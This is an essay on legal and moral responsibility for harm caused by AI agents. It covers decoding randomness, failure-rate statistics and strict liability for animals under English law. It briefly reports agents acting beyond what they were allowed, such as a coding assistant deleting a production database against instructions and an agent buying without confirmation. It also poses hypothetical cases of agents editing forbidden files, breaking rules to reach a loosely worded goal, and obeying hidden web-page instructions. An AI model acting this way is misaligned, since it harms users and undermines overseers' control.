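# Does Designed Randomness or Autonomy in AI Agents Create a Responsibility Gap?

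## The argument that no one is responsible for a learning machine

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to owe an answer, but no one can justly be held responsible. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. Philosophers and lawyers now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions with little human supervision. An agent may write and run code, send messages, spend money or change records. A developer builds the model, a deployer puts it into service, and a user gives the agent a task. One company or person may fill more than one of these roles.

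Such agents have already acted against their instructions and safeguards. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists, among other recent incidents, a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Does it follow that no person is responsible for what happened?

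### Control, knowledge and the learning elevator

Matthias starts from ordinary machines, where responsibility falls on whoever has control. The manufacturer supplies an operating manual, written or implied, that describes how the machine behaves in normal use. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle that works properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

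Learning machines upset this arrangement, and the argument that they do so runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control to bring about something else.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while it operates, in response to surroundings that its maker did not design. The maker therefore cannot predict or control its particular actions.
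3. The operator cannot do so either. The machine acts without waiting for approval, and it often works too fast, or with too much information, for a person to supervise it.
4. So it is unjust to hold either the maker or the operator responsible for those actions.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
6. A growing class of harms therefore has no person who can justly bear responsibility for them.

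Matthias illustrates this with an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the delay costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had by then changed its own parameters to suit the building. Even a mathematical proof that the system will eventually reach the shortest average wait would not let anyone predict where a given car will be on a given morning. Such a system learns by reinforcement, trying out actions and adjusting itself according to the results, so it cannot improve without trying some that turn out badly.

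His other well-known example is AIBO, a robot pet that Sony introduced in 1999. He imagines an advanced version that adjusts its own gait, discovers that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. Is the manufacturer responsible, or the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody?

The two cases differ because the executive loses only money, while the child suffers an injury, which the law compensates far more readily. Nobody may have foreseen the gallop, but a collision between a moving robot and a small child in a flat is easy to foresee. Premise 2 is about particular actions, so it supports the conclusion only if responsibility must attach to the particular action and cannot attach to an earlier decision to build, sell or switch on such a machine.

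Matthias raises the second possibility in a footnote to the elevator case but sets it aside. He allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning of their dangers, but calls this "a different point". It is a different point if the question is who deserves blame for the half-hour wait itself, though it may be the only one that matters to an injured child's family. In another footnote, on a program that diagnoses lung cancer, he writes that society as a whole chooses to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. That may well be true, but it does not settle who should pay when harm occurs, and it hardly justifies leaving the patient to bear the loss.

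He also grants that harm for which no one is responsible is not new. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and the public bears the loss. But he claims that learning machines will make such cases common in settings where people expect someone to be held responsible.

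### Four things "responsible" can mean

Matthias gives two senses of "responsible". A responsible person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or is a proper target for reactions such as resentment, gratitude, censure and praise. He then says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, including liability. This creates a problem for his argument, because premise 1 is much more plausible for some kinds of responsibility than for others.

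Blameworthiness means deserving blame or punishment. Answerability means owing others an explanation or a response for what happened, whether or not one is to blame. Liability to compensate is a legal duty to pay for a harm. Criminal guilt normally requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, and it exposes a person to punishment by the state. Often some of these apply and others don't. For example, an employer whose driver carelessly hits a cyclist usually has to pay, even though the employer did nothing wrong and would not be prosecuted.

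The law also uses several standards of fault. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that in the United Kingdom a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a loss. The duty goes back to *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) and covers people whom one's conduct closely affects. Recklessness means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. Strict liability requires defendants to compensate for harm even if they took reasonable care, and it applies to keepers of some animals.

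Premise 1 looks strong as a claim about blame, because few people would resent a person for something she could neither know about nor prevent. It is weak as a claim about compensation, because strict liability makes people pay even when they are not at fault. Negligence and recklessness lie in between. Negligence requires a risk that the defendant should have foreseen, and recklessness requires one that she recognised, but neither requires her to have foreseen the particular event.

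Someone who believes in the gap can appeal to the definition in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), which describes a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how responsibility is attributed and how people think it ought to be. The paper also observes that when a thing causes harm, the law normally traces the harm to a person, for instance through product liability or no-fault liability for animals, or else treats it as an act of God. If the gap is a mismatch of this kind, finding a defendant does not refute it, because the defendant might be the wrong one. The claim that a gap exists is then about whether the rules are just, and it has to be tested rule by rule.

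Negligence is difficult to apply to users of agents because it depends on foreseeability, and an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the steps that the task itself requires may be foreseeable while others are not, and user liability may become more relevant as the dangers of agents become better known. If so, the responsibility gap for users should narrow with each publicised accident. Agents with no human operator are a harder case. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) restates the argument for such agents and warns that responsibility may become too diffuse to have any force.

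### Where an agent's unpredictability comes from

Matthias was writing about the neural networks, genetic algorithms and robots of the early 2000s. Most agents today run on a large language model, and *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how chance enters such a system. The model processes the text so far and gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

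The decoder can take the most probable token every time. It can also sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that someone chooses. A low temperature concentrates probability on the token with the highest score, and a high temperature spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service agent with four possible next steps:

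| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

With the scores unchanged, raising the temperature increases the agent's chance of refusing the customer from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen. Whoever sets the temperature controls how many customers are refused, but cannot predict which ones.

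Designed stochasticity is randomness that a system's makers build into how it chooses its outputs or actions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software-repair tasks. In one set-up, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks on average at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, a setting that allows less randomness. For another model, Devstral-2, the setting made no significant difference. Randomness therefore sometimes improves results, and a company that accepts it for that reason has chosen to give up some predictability in return.

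Long chains of actions magnify the effect. In a chatbot, a different token often changes only the wording, but in an agent it can change an action, such as whether a database query covers only active accounts or pending ones too. The result of that action is added to the text and affects the next step. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then follow different strategies. Small risks of error also add up, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes a chain of a hundred steps only about 37% of the time.

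The agent's surroundings also change. Web pages and databases get updated, services time out, and people reply in different ways. The decoder doesn't cause these changes, and no decoder setting can remove them.

Even at a temperature of zero, an agent is not fully repeatable. A commercial service processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests in each batch can slightly alter the calculation. When the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, this small difference can change which one the model picks. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, ten runs of the same set-up at temperature 0 solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks.

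An investigator can still find a good explanation for a run that involved this kind of randomness. The decoder's draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same state. Hydari and Iqbal point out that an investigator can replay or approximate a bad run if someone logged the original context, the results of each tool and the decoding settings. This matters for answerability because a deployer with good logs can often give an account of what happened. A deployer without them may be unable to, but the failure to keep them was a human decision.

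### Randomness, autonomy and opacity

People in this debate tend to confuse randomness, autonomy and opacity. Randomness means that the same input can lead to different outputs. Autonomy means that a system can choose its own steps without a person approving each one, and it does not imply free will. Opacity means that people cannot tell from a system's inner workings why it did what it did. A roulette wheel is random but neither autonomous nor opaque. An elevator that dispatches itself by a fixed, published rule has autonomy without randomness or opacity. A neural network that always returns its top-scoring answer can be repeatable and still opaque.

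Matthias's 2004 argument rests mainly on autonomy and opacity, and above all on learning during operation. Learning during operation describes current agents only loosely, because in standard use a language model's internal parameters stay fixed while it works. Only the text it receives changes (the conversation, stored notes and retrieved documents). Before release, a developer can therefore test the same model that will later act, which the elevator company in Matthias's example could not do. But no developer can test every situation. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a passage of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has nearly 10⁹⁴ possible forms.

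*Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) explicitly links randomness to the responsibility gap. It describes agents' autonomy as stochastic, because steps and outputs vary by chance; dynamic, because each exchange depends on earlier ones; and fluid, because the balance of control between user and system shifts with context. For example, two researchers who ask the same agent about climate policy may receive quite different reports, one based on econometrics and the other on political feasibility, because the agent happened to find different journals early on.

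Mukherjee and Chang argue that liability depends on how far the user controls the output and how well the maker can foresee uses and harms. A lawyer who drafts a contract with a chatbot controls the result and is responsible for it. The maker of a tool for one narrow purpose, such as medical diagnosis, can anticipate what may go wrong. Agents weaken both the user's control and the maker's foresight. Mukherjee and Chang imagine an agent built to draft contracts that comes, through use, to make financial forecasts, and gets one badly wrong. The maker objects that nobody should have used it for forecasting, and the user replies that it had shown it could forecast. They also imagine an agent that screens job applicants and drifts into discrimination. US law makes employers liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot be an employee.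 They argue that the organisation may therefore benefit from the savings while escaping liability.

These examples do not show that no one is responsible. The forecasting case has two possible defendants, each with an argument against the other, and courts routinely decide such disputes. In the hiring case, the same two authors concede in a later article that US anti-discrimination law already holds employers liable for algorithmic tools with a discriminatory effect, even when an outside vendor built the tool. Randomness also matters very little in either case. The problems come from a change of purpose over time, or from the difficulty of separating the human contribution from the machine's, and a system with no random element could raise them too.

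That later article, Mukherjee and Chang's *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), still accepts the responsibility gap but also describes the opposite error, in which the nearest human is blamed despite having had little real control. The researcher Madeleine Elish named this the moral crumple zone. The article favours strict liability or no-fault compensation in some sectors, so that courts would not have to trace the origin of each act. Their companion piece, *Operational Agency* (2026), takes a more conservative approach. It proposes that courts treat an agent's goals, predictions and safety design as evidence of the intent, foresight and care of the people behind it. If that can work, there is a human contribution, even though it is hard to trace.

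### Predicting a rate and predicting an event

Matthias considers an objection to his own argument, that a learning machine's behaviour may be statistically predictable. He replies in footnote 19 that a statistical fact, such as that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best performance, is "not a guarantee against errors of the machine", and so does not help with the question of responsibility.

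Consider what such a fact can do. Suppose that an agent has a probability p of causing some specified harm each time it runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Let p be 1 in 10,000 and n be 50,000. The expected number of failures is 50,000 × 0.0001 = 5. The chance of no failures is 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one is about 99.3%. On the same assumptions, the chance of between one and ten failures is 98%.

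For any single run, the best prediction is that nothing will go wrong, and that prediction is correct 9,999 times in 10,000. A deployer cannot say which customer will be harmed, but can be almost certain that some customer will be. Matthias is right that the statistic does not predict the particular event, and his footnote would be a sufficient answer if responsibility required foreseeing that event.

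Most precautions do not require knowing which run will fail. A company can add a check, buy insurance, set money aside or cancel the launch based on the failure rate alone. Safety engineers routinely work this way. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which can be set without knowing which flight will fail. Negligence also concerns care against a foreseeable kind of harm. A known failure rate is good evidence that the harm was foreseeable, but it does not settle whether the deployer took reasonable care. That depends partly on how serious the harm is, so five failures in 50,000 runs may be acceptable for late parcels but indefensible for deleted medical records.

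Real requests carry different risks. If request i has probability pᵢ of failure, the chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and show that developers can estimate the highest of these probabilities before release. They measure how likely each test request is to produce a given bad output, even if it usually does not. They fit a line to the way risk rises among the ten riskiest requests, then extend it to estimate the highest risk in a much larger set. When they used samples of 900 requests to forecast misuse risks for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a wide margin, but a developer with such a forecast still knows much more about the risk before release than one without it.

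Failures also cluster on particular tasks, which makes them more predictable than the failure rate alone suggests. Rabanser and colleagues stress that, of two agents with the same failure rate, one may always fail on the same tenth of its tasks while the other fails on every task a tenth of the time. A user can learn which tasks to keep from the first agent, but has no such option with the second. Actual agents show some of both patterns. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, which in one set-up solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every task had carried that same chance, five attempts would have produced at least one success on about 88% of tasks. The real figure was 52.9%, so a large share of the tasks were close to hopeless for that agent, and repeated testing would have shown which. Yet it solved only 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts, so success on many others depended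 on luck. More recently, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reported a similar mix. Across 50 repeated tasks, results varied between runs on 18% of tasks for one model and up to 46% for another.

The weakest point of the calculation above is its assumption that the runs are independent. Correlation leaves the expected number of failures at five but changes how they are distributed. Suppose that the 50,000 runs fall into 500 groups of 100, and that the runs in each group either all succeed or all fail. The chance of any failure drops from 99.3% to about 5%, but a failure now harms at least a hundred people at once. If all 50,000 runs succeed or fail together, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they all fail. A deployer also learns less from a clean record when runs are correlated. If the runs were independent, 50,000 successes in a row would be strong evidence that the true failure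 rate was below 1 in 10,000, but with the grouped runs, a record that clean would occur about 95% of the time even at that rate.

There are good reasons to expect some correlation between agents' errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that relies on it. In an experiment with simulated prediction markets, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents built on the same model, so ten of them were about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. Those agents were all answering the same questions, and agents doing different work for different customers would presumably share fewer mistakes. Changing supplier may not help much. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026)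 found that errors were more strongly correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weaker models from the same company. Removing the randomness could make matters worse, since a deterministic agent that mishandles a common request will tend to mishandle it for everyone who sends it. The developer is better placed than any single deployer to notice such a pattern, because each deployer sees only a small part of it.

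Finally, a rate can be estimated only for harms that someone has thought to count. Jones and colleagues had to specify each dangerous behaviour before they could measure it. If nobody had imagined a kind of harm, and reasonable testing would not have revealed it, there is no estimate of p to put into the formula, and Matthias's premise about knowledge still applies.

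## Three runaway horses and strict liability for animals

Shortly after midnight on 29 August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from the hotel he managed in Torquay, in south-west England. He saw a loose horse on the main road and slowed down. A second horse, which he had not seen, ran into his car. The collision killed the horse and seriously injured Mirvahedy.

The horse, called Jester, belonged to Andrew and Susan Henley, who kept it in a field with two ponies. Something had frightened all three animals so badly that they broke through an electric fence, a second fence and a strip of undergrowth, then ran about a mile to the main road. Nobody discovered what it was. The trial judge found that the fencing was adequate and that the Henleys had not been negligent. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, nevertheless held them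 liable. Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reported that the majority was three to two.

These facts fit most of Matthias's description of a learning machine. The horses chose their own course, their keepers could neither predict nor control it that night, and no investigation could fully explain it afterwards. Mirvahedy still got compensation.

### How the Animals Act works

The Henleys were liable under the *Animals Act 1971*, which applies in England and Wales. The relevant sections deal with compensation, while a keeper's criminal liability falls under other rules. The Act follows a 1967 report by the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms. According to the Court of Appeal in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001), the Commission favoured strict liability because people who keep dangerous animals create a special risk and can insure against it more easily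 than potential victims can. Three other law reform bodies had preferred to leave the matter to the law of negligence.

A keeper is anyone who owns or possesses an animal. An animal can therefore have several keepers, and one may have to compensate another. In *Flack v Hudson*, for example, the owner of a horse knew that farm machinery frightened it, but the rider did not. The horse bolted when a tractor approached, and the rider died. The court held that the owner could be liable even though the rider was also a keeper.

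The keeper's liability depends on whether the animal belongs to a dangerous species. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. A tiger meets both requirements. A horse can cause severe damage, but horses are commonly domesticated, so they are not a dangerous species.

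Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes, regardless of the keeper's precautions, the keeper's knowledge of the danger, or the animal's own temperament. This approach is older than the Act. In the standard illustration, *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog barked at a trained circus elephant, which chased the dog and knocked down a booth, injuring a performer inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was about as dangerous as a cow, but held the circus strictly liable because elephants as a class are dangerous.

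Section 2(2) covers all other species. The keeper is liable, even without negligence, if three conditions are met:

1. The animal was likely to cause that kind of damage unless someone restrained it, or the damage was likely to be severe if it did occur.
2. This likelihood was due to a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or that the species normally shows only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
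3. The keeper knew of the characteristic. An employee's knowledge counts as the keeper's if the employee was in charge of the animal.

In Mirvahedy's case the first condition was easy to satisfy, because a horse that hits a car is likely to injure someone severely. Susan Henley, an experienced horsewoman, agreed that she knew frightened horses run away and may ignore obstacles, which satisfied the third. The dispute was about the second condition, because bolting is normal for a frightened horse. The majority held that bolting met the condition, since horses do not normally bolt except in particular circumstances. Lord Scott dissented. He thought Parliament meant to impose strict liability for ordinary species only when an animal had an abnormal trait that its keeper knew about, and to leave everything else to negligence.

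Many judges would have preferred Lord Scott's reading. In *Turnbull v Warrener* (2012), the Court of Appeal had to follow the majority, but one judge called the drafting "grotesque" and all three doubted that Parliament had intended the results. MPs have tried to change the law. One introduced a bill to add a defence of reasonable care and complained of "the inequity of punishment without blame" (Horse & Hound, *MP seeks to amend Animals Act*). A different bill failed in 2008 because fewer than 40 MPs were present (Horse & Hound, *'Disappointing' end to Animals Act Private Members Bill*).

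The complaint about punishment confuses two kinds of responsibility, blame and liability. The court decided that the Henleys should bear the cost of an accident that was not Mirvahedy's fault either, without punishing them or finding that they deserved blame. It is reasonable to ask whether that is fair, and Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading judgment for the majority, set out both sides. Perhaps people who choose to keep an animal they know can be dangerous should bear the risk, or perhaps everyone should accept the ordinary risks of common animals as part of life. He said the choice belonged to Parliament. The critics of *Mirvahedy* object that the law makes a careful person pay, which is the opposite of a responsibility gap.

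The Act also provides defences. Keepers are not liable if the damage was wholly the victim's own fault, if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk, or, in some circumstances, if the victim was trespassing. The second defence decided *Turnbull*. Nadine Turnbull, an experienced rider, was cantering on a friend's horse in a type of bridle it had first worn that day. The horse swerved through a gap in a hedge and she fell. She lost her claim because she knew, as the owner did, that a horse might not respond properly to unfamiliar equipment.

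### What the keeper has to know

The third condition, knowledge, matters most for unpredictable systems. If a keeper had to know that this particular animal was likely to do what it did, victims of a well-behaved animal's first accident would never be compensated.

The Court of Appeal rejected such a strict test in *Welsh v Stokes* (2007). Aimee Welsh, a 17-year-old trainee at a stable yard, suffered head injuries when a pony with no history of misbehaviour reared and fell on her. Horse & Hound's *Court of Appeal to rule on liability case* reported that Welsh could not remember the accident and that the only witness was never found. The court agreed that the keepers were not negligent but held them strictly liable because they knew that horses can rear. *Welsh v Stokes and Another* quotes Lord Justice Dyson as saying that a keeper who knows how horses in general behave in particular circumstances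 does not need "some additional and more particular knowledge" about the individual horse.

In *Ford v Seymour Williams* (2021), the Court of Appeal refused to read the rule so broadly that a keeper would be liable whenever a horse reared, which all horses can do. Lisa Ford, a groom, was riding a 19-year-old horse called Tommy when he stopped, reared and fell on top of her. The horse died within minutes. The trial judge found that the probable cause was a sudden internal failure, most likely of the heart or blood vessels. Everyone knew that horses rear when disobedient, and Tommy had reared before. But neither side's equestrian expert had ever known a horse to rear because of a catastrophic internal injury, and there was no evidence that Ford or her employer had either.

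Ford's claim failed. Lady Justice Carr held that the keeper must know of both the behaviour and the kind of circumstance that produced it. Tommy's keeper accepted that he would have been liable if Tommy had simply been disobedient. The trial judge gave the example of a farmer who knows that stags are dangerous in the rutting season. That knowledge should not make the farmer liable if a stag that everyone believed docile attacks at another time of year.

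*Ford* and *Mirvahedy* differ in how specifically the court described the circumstance. In *Mirvahedy*, nobody knew what had happened in the field, but the court described the circumstance as fright, and the Henleys knew what fright does to horses. They did not need to know what would cause it, or that their own horses were frightened that night. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Hale considered requiring that last kind of knowledge and decided against it. She said that the Act's wording did not require it, and that a keeper who knows the general tendency can take extra care and buy insurance in advance.

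As Ford's barrister pointed out, this creates an awkward incentive, because the more a victim discovers about the cause of an accident, the harder it may be to prove that the keeper knew about that cause. The Court of Appeal replied only that each case depends on its own evidence. If the evidence of an internal failure had been weaker and the judge had attributed Tommy's behaviour to disobedience, Ford would apparently have won.

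*Freeman v Higher Park Farm* (2008), which the judges in *Ford* relied on, sets a further limit. A horse bucked as it began to canter and threw its rider. The claim failed on this point because there was no evidence that horses in general buck at particular times or in particular circumstances. Those circumstances must be ones that someone could have "described and predicted". A court can impose strict liability for a horse that bolts for an unknown reason when frightened, but not for an ordinary horse that bucks from time to time in no particular circumstances.

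### Is an AI agent a tiger or a horse?

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook proposes a new law on AI agents, adapted from the Animals Act. He suggests that a user who releases an agent is a little like someone who lets a wild animal loose. The user would be the agent's keeper, and the "dangerous species" might include agents with known criminal features, agents without safeguards, and openly available models that nobody has tested adequately for misuse. A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be liable for the resulting harm.

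Under the first half of the Act's definition, a species is dangerous only if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands. Agents are not domesticated in the biological sense, but if the nearest equivalent is ordinary use under human direction, office assistants and coding agents are already more like horses than tigers, and the definition would exclude most agents. That would be a poor reason to treat them leniently. Horses had lived alongside people for thousands of years before Parliament decided what their keepers should pay for, while a new agent can reach millions of users within weeks of its release. An agent's common use is therefore much weaker evidence that people understand its risks.

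Whether an agent meets the second half of the definition, severe damage, depends on what it is able to do. A model that can only read public web pages will rarely cause severe damage by itself. The same model with a company's administrator password could destroy the company's records. A deployer can choose an agent's permissions separately from its model, whereas a tiger's claws come with its temperament. A sensible law would therefore treat some agents like tigers because of their permissions, even if they run on an ordinary model.

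#### What would count as the species?

The AI equivalent of a species could be at least three things: the model family, a particular version of the model, or the configured agent with its instructions and tools. *Behrens* supports a broad class. The circus argued that Burmese elephants were tamer than others, but the judge refused to treat them separately. The present Act defines species to include sub-species and varieties, so a similar argument might have a better chance today. In a later case about a dog, *Hunt v Wallis* (1994), the court compared the animal with others of its breed.

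A version is probably the closest equivalent to a breed for predicting an agent's behaviour. Copies of one version share the same parameters, so tests on some copies are good evidence about the rest. But the developer may replace the version behind a deployed agent overnight, which may leave the deployer's knowledge out of date. The configured agent is the better unit for judging the severity of damage, because permissions vary between copies. A law that used one definition of species for both purposes would misjudge either behaviour or severity.

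The choice of species can decide a case. Suppose one version of a coding model sometimes edits files it was told to leave alone, at about the same rate in all conditions, and other models almost never do this. If the species is coding agents in general, the trait is unusual, and a deployer who knows about it is strictly liable. If the species is that version, the trait is normal and is not confined to particular circumstances, so the second condition fails. Deployers would argue for the narrow class and victims for the broad one.

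Krook makes the related point that punishing a whole AI model directly would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong. But this is no objection to judging danger by class when a human pays the compensation. In the circus case, the court treated the elephant as a typical elephant without penalizing the animal itself.

#### Who would be the keeper?

The Act's test, ownership or possession, works well for a horse in a field but is harder to apply to an agent that runs on a developer's computers, follows a deployer's instructions and does a task for a user. The user may possess only a password. The developer usually owns the model and can switch it off, while the deployer decides what the agent may access. Since the Act allows an animal to have several keepers, an adapted law could make more than one of these parties liable and let them divide the cost by contract.

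Making only the user the keeper would be a mistake. A horse's breeder is not its keeper after the sale, which seems reasonable because a breeder has limited influence over how a foal turns out. An AI developer has much more influence over its model, since it trains the model and can test it before release and correct it afterwards. Krook does propose strict liability for developers whose agents cause systemic harm, but that would not help someone whose loss was serious for them without being systemic.

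The defence of accepting a risk would also matter. Users who know that agents sometimes delete things may, like Turnbull, be held to have accepted that risk by choosing to use one. People who never agreed to deal with the agent, such as those whose records it deletes, would be in a stronger position. A customer would also have a good reply to the defence if the developer knew about a specific defect and did not disclose it, as the rider's side had in *Flack v Hudson*.

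#### What damage would count?

The first condition is easy to apply to some agents because it does not require damage to be probable. In *Turnbull*, Lord Justice Maurice Kay said that "likely" means "reasonably to be expected", and it is enough that the damage would be severe if it happened. An agent that deletes a hospital's records once in a million runs could satisfy this condition.

The result depends on how specifically the question describes the accident. Lord Justice Lewison observed in the same case that a fall from a rearing horse onto a hard road, with the horse landing on top, is obviously likely to cause severe injury. Most falls from horses do not cause severe injury. Similarly, the same accident involving an AI agent can be described as wiping the only copy of a database or as making a mistake, and severe loss may be likely under the first description but not the second.

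The type of loss is a larger obstacle. The Act defines damage to include death, injury, disease and mental impairment. It does not mention pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. AI agents often cause such losses, for instance by making a bad purchase or sending a confidential price list to a competitor. An adapted Act would have to state whether these losses count. If they did not, the executive in Matthias's example, who is stuck on the 34th floor, would get no compensation even under strict liability.

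### Misbehaviour that nobody could have expected

Krook sees a problem with his proposal. If an agent has never done anything dangerous before, its user does not know of the danger and is not liable. Krook writes that if misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the user wanted, is "random and sporadic", users will find it hard to know that their agents are dangerous.

This worry is misplaced for agents in a dangerous class, at least under the Act as it stands. Section 2(1), which covers dangerous species such as tigers, does not require any knowledge on the keeper's part. Krook describes strict liability for a dangerous species as depending on the keeper's knowledge, but gives the example of a dog known to have attacked people, and dogs fall under section 2(2).

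For agents that resemble horses, *Welsh* resolves much of the worry. Ivor had a clean record, but his keepers were still liable. Similarly, a user could be liable without knowing that this particular agent was likely to misbehave, provided the user knew how agents of this type behave in the relevant circumstances. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up a pyramid scheme. Krook is right that the user lacks criminal intent, but for compensation it might be enough that the user knew an agent with a loosely worded goal may break rules to reach it. A loosely worded goal is a circumstance that someone can describe and predict, as is a web page with hidden instructions for any agent that reads it.

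A user who had never heard of such behaviour would still escape liability, as the keeper in *Ford* did. But ignorance is a less convincing excuse for a company that deploys thousands of agents and employs people to monitor them, because an employee's knowledge can count as the company's. Developers can hardly claim ignorance either, since they have begun to measure how often agents misbehave.

Randomness causes a different difficulty under the second condition, before the question of knowledge arises. An agent might handle the same routine request 10,000 times and, in one run, cancel the wrong customer's account because the decoder drew an improbable token. Suppose nothing was unusual about the request, the customer or the time of day, and all agents of this kind make the same error at about the same rate. The behaviour is then neither unusual for the species nor limited to particular circumstances,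 so the claim fails under *Freeman*. Lord Justice Stanley Burnton's remarks in *Turnbull* support this result. He thought that an animal's unprecedented, one-off action was not a characteristic of the animal, and doubted whether something that fewer than 1% of horses do in a new bridle could be one.

The victim could reply that "acting on a random draw" is itself a particular circumstance. This might work, since the Court of Appeal in *Welsh* read "normal" to cover behaviour that is natural for a species even if uncommon. But the reply resembles the argument that failed in *Ford*, where the claimant said that rearing was normal in horses whatever had caused it. The court found it startling that this would make every keeper of a rearing horse liable. Acting on a random draw is also present in every run, so it does not distinguish one run from another.

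This result is odd because the deployer may know the agent's failure rate to several decimal places. That knowledge fully satisfies the third condition, but the deployer escapes strict liability because the second is not met. The victim would then have to prove negligence, which may be difficult if the deployer took all the usual precautions.

The gap comes from the drafting of the Act and would be easy to close. The Law Commission's 1967 draft of section 2(2) had no second condition, so keepers would have been liable for animals they knew had dangerous characteristics, however normal those characteristics were. As the Court of Appeal explained in *Ford*, Parliament added the condition after critics objected that the draft would impose strict liability for quite ordinary animal behaviour. That objection has some force for horses and dogs, but less for a machine whose developer chose how much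 randomness to give it and whose deployer profits from the runs that go well. A law on AI agents could omit the second condition, as the 1967 draft did.

An adapted Act should also deal with the awkward incentive in *Ford*. A deployer with detailed logs might be able to show that its agent failed because of an obscure interaction that no one had heard of, and so avoid liability. Without logs, a court might settle for a general description, such as "confused by a long task", of a problem the deployer already knew about. The adapted Act could avoid this by making deployers liable for the broad kind of failure, whatever triggered it.

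### The American and German rules

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which guides many courts in the United States, differs from the English approach to horses. It is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 22 makes owners and possessors of wild animals strictly liable for physical harm the animals cause. Section 23 extends this to any other animal with a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for its category, if the owner knows or has reason to know of the tendency and the harm results from it. Lord Scott thought the English Act meant something close to this. Frightened horses normally bolt, so under section 23 Mirvahedy would probably have had to prove negligence, which he had already failed to do.

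Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes the keeper of an animal liable if it kills or injures someone or damages property, even if the keeper knew of no dangerous tendency. German courts explain the rule by the risk that an animal will act on its own impulses in ways no one can predict. But if a domestic animal serves the keeper's occupation, business or livelihood, the keeper can avoid liability by proving that they supervised it with reasonable care or that the damage would have happened even with such care.

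| Rule | Must the keeper know of the danger? | Does reasonable care excuse the keeper? | Runaway horses like the Henleys' |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, dangerous species | No | No | Not covered |
| England, other species | Yes, but knowledge of the species can be enough | No | Keeper liable |
| US *Restatement*, wild animals | No | No | Not covered |
| US *Restatement*, abnormally dangerous animals | Yes, or have reason to know | No | Probably not covered, because bolting is normal |
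| Germany, animals in general | No | No | Keeper liable |
| Germany, domestic working animals | No | Yes, if the keeper proves it | Keeper probably not liable |

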